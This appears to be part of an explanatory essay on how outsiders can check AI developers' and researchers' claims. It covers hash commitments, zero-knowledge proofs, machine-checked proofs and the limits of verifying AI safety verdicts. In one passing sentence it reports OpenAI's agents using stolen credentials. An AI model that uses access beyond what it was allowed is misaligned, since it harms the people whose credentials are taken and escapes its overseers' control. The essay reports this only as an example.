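A *cryptographic hash*, the short string that Anthropic used for unrepaired software flaws, lets an evaluator prove that it fixed its test plan in advance without revealing the plan before the test. The evaluator writes down the test questions, the threshold and the number of planned runs, then publishes only the document's hash. This keeps the questions hidden so that developers can't train a model on them. After the test, the evaluator releases the document so that anyone can check it against the hash.

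If the hashed document says only "pass" or "fail", an outsider can hash both words and see which matches, so the evaluator has to add a long random string before hashing. A dishonest source can also publish hashes of 100 contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, a source should state how many documents it has hashed and promise to reveal them all by a certain date. Even then, a hash proves only that the document existed when the hash was published, and is not evidence that anything in it is true.

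### Proving a finding without revealing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a skeptic that a claim is true without revealing why. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben is color-blind and suspects they are the same color. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. He then shows them again, and Ann says whether he swapped them.

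If the balls were the same color, Ann could only guess and would be right half the time, so her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 1,048,576. If the balls differ, she is right every time, so 20 correct answers have a likelihood ratio of about a million. If Ben starts at odds of 1 to 999 that the balls differ, he should end at about 1,050 to 1. He still doesn't know which ball is red, because Ann told him only whether he had swapped them, which he already knew.

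Ann's motives don't matter here. The chance that she passes the test by luck corresponds to *m* in the model of a biased source, and Ben can make it as small as he likes by adding rounds. Someone watching a video of the test has less reason than Ben to be convinced, because Ann and Ben could have agreed on the coin tosses beforehand. Cryptographers solve this by producing a file that anyone can check. The prover first commits to a message, and the challenges are then computed from a hash of it, so the prover can't choose them.

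In *Cheesecloth* (2023), Cuéllar and colleagues used zero-knowledge proofs to show that they knew inputs that would trigger real security flaws in older versions of widely used software. One was Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that had exposed private data on many websites. The flaws were already public, so the work demonstrated the technique but did not settle an ongoing dispute.

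In March 2026, Google researchers reported that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin with far fewer resources than earlier estimates had suggested. They kept the design of the attack secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had a design of the stated size that worked on test inputs. The security firm Trail of Bits then found mistakes in the program that checked the design, and exploited them to produce a valid-looking proof of an even better attack, which it did not have. Google corrected the program, and its own result did not depend on the mistakes. But skeptics could trust the proof only to the extent that someone competent had examined what it proved.

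A company that has completely broken a cipher has an easier way to convince a skeptic. The skeptic can encrypt a random message with a fresh key and ask the company to decrypt it. Success would be overwhelming evidence and would reveal nothing about the method. But the test would reveal which cipher was broken, information that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December. It also would not work for a flaw that only weakens a system slightly.

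A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a particular AI model got a particular score on an evaluation, without revealing the model or the questions. This would answer a critic who suspects that the company invented the score. It would not show that the questions measure danger, that the company tested the model it sells, or that the model behaved as it would in real use. Producing such a proof for a large model also takes far more computation than running the model.

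### Proofs that a computer can check

In a machine-checked proof, every step is written in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the last. The reader has to trust the checker, which many people have examined, but not the person or AI that wrote the proof. When OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, people argued bitterly over whether the company had adopted an unpublished method, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Critics who thought OpenAI had behaved badly could still accept the theorem, because the checker would have rejected a false step from anyone.

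Proofs of this kind can also cover software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. One result is that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error, as long as they run a single thread and their inputs don't exceed a set size. Someone who distrusts Anthropic can run the checker, but they also have to read the statement that was proved and decide whether it covers the danger they care about. For example, a proof that a sandbox has no memory errors would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from using stolen credentials.

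Most safety verdicts can't be proved mathematically because nobody can state them precisely enough. Whether a model would help a novice build a weapon depends on what novices know, how patient they are and what they can buy, none of which can be derived from axioms. Even a claim about the model alone, such as "it will never deceive its users", would need a mathematical definition of deception and a proof that covers every possible conversation. Researchers can prove simple properties of small neural networks, but not claims like that about the largest ones.

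In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature even to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. Cotra, who works at METR, would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge the scientific reasoning for themselves and notice which investigators were careless or too friendly. METR's report on Anthropic, published six weeks later, could only partly meet this standard, because outsiders can't evaluate reasoning that rests on redacted evidence.
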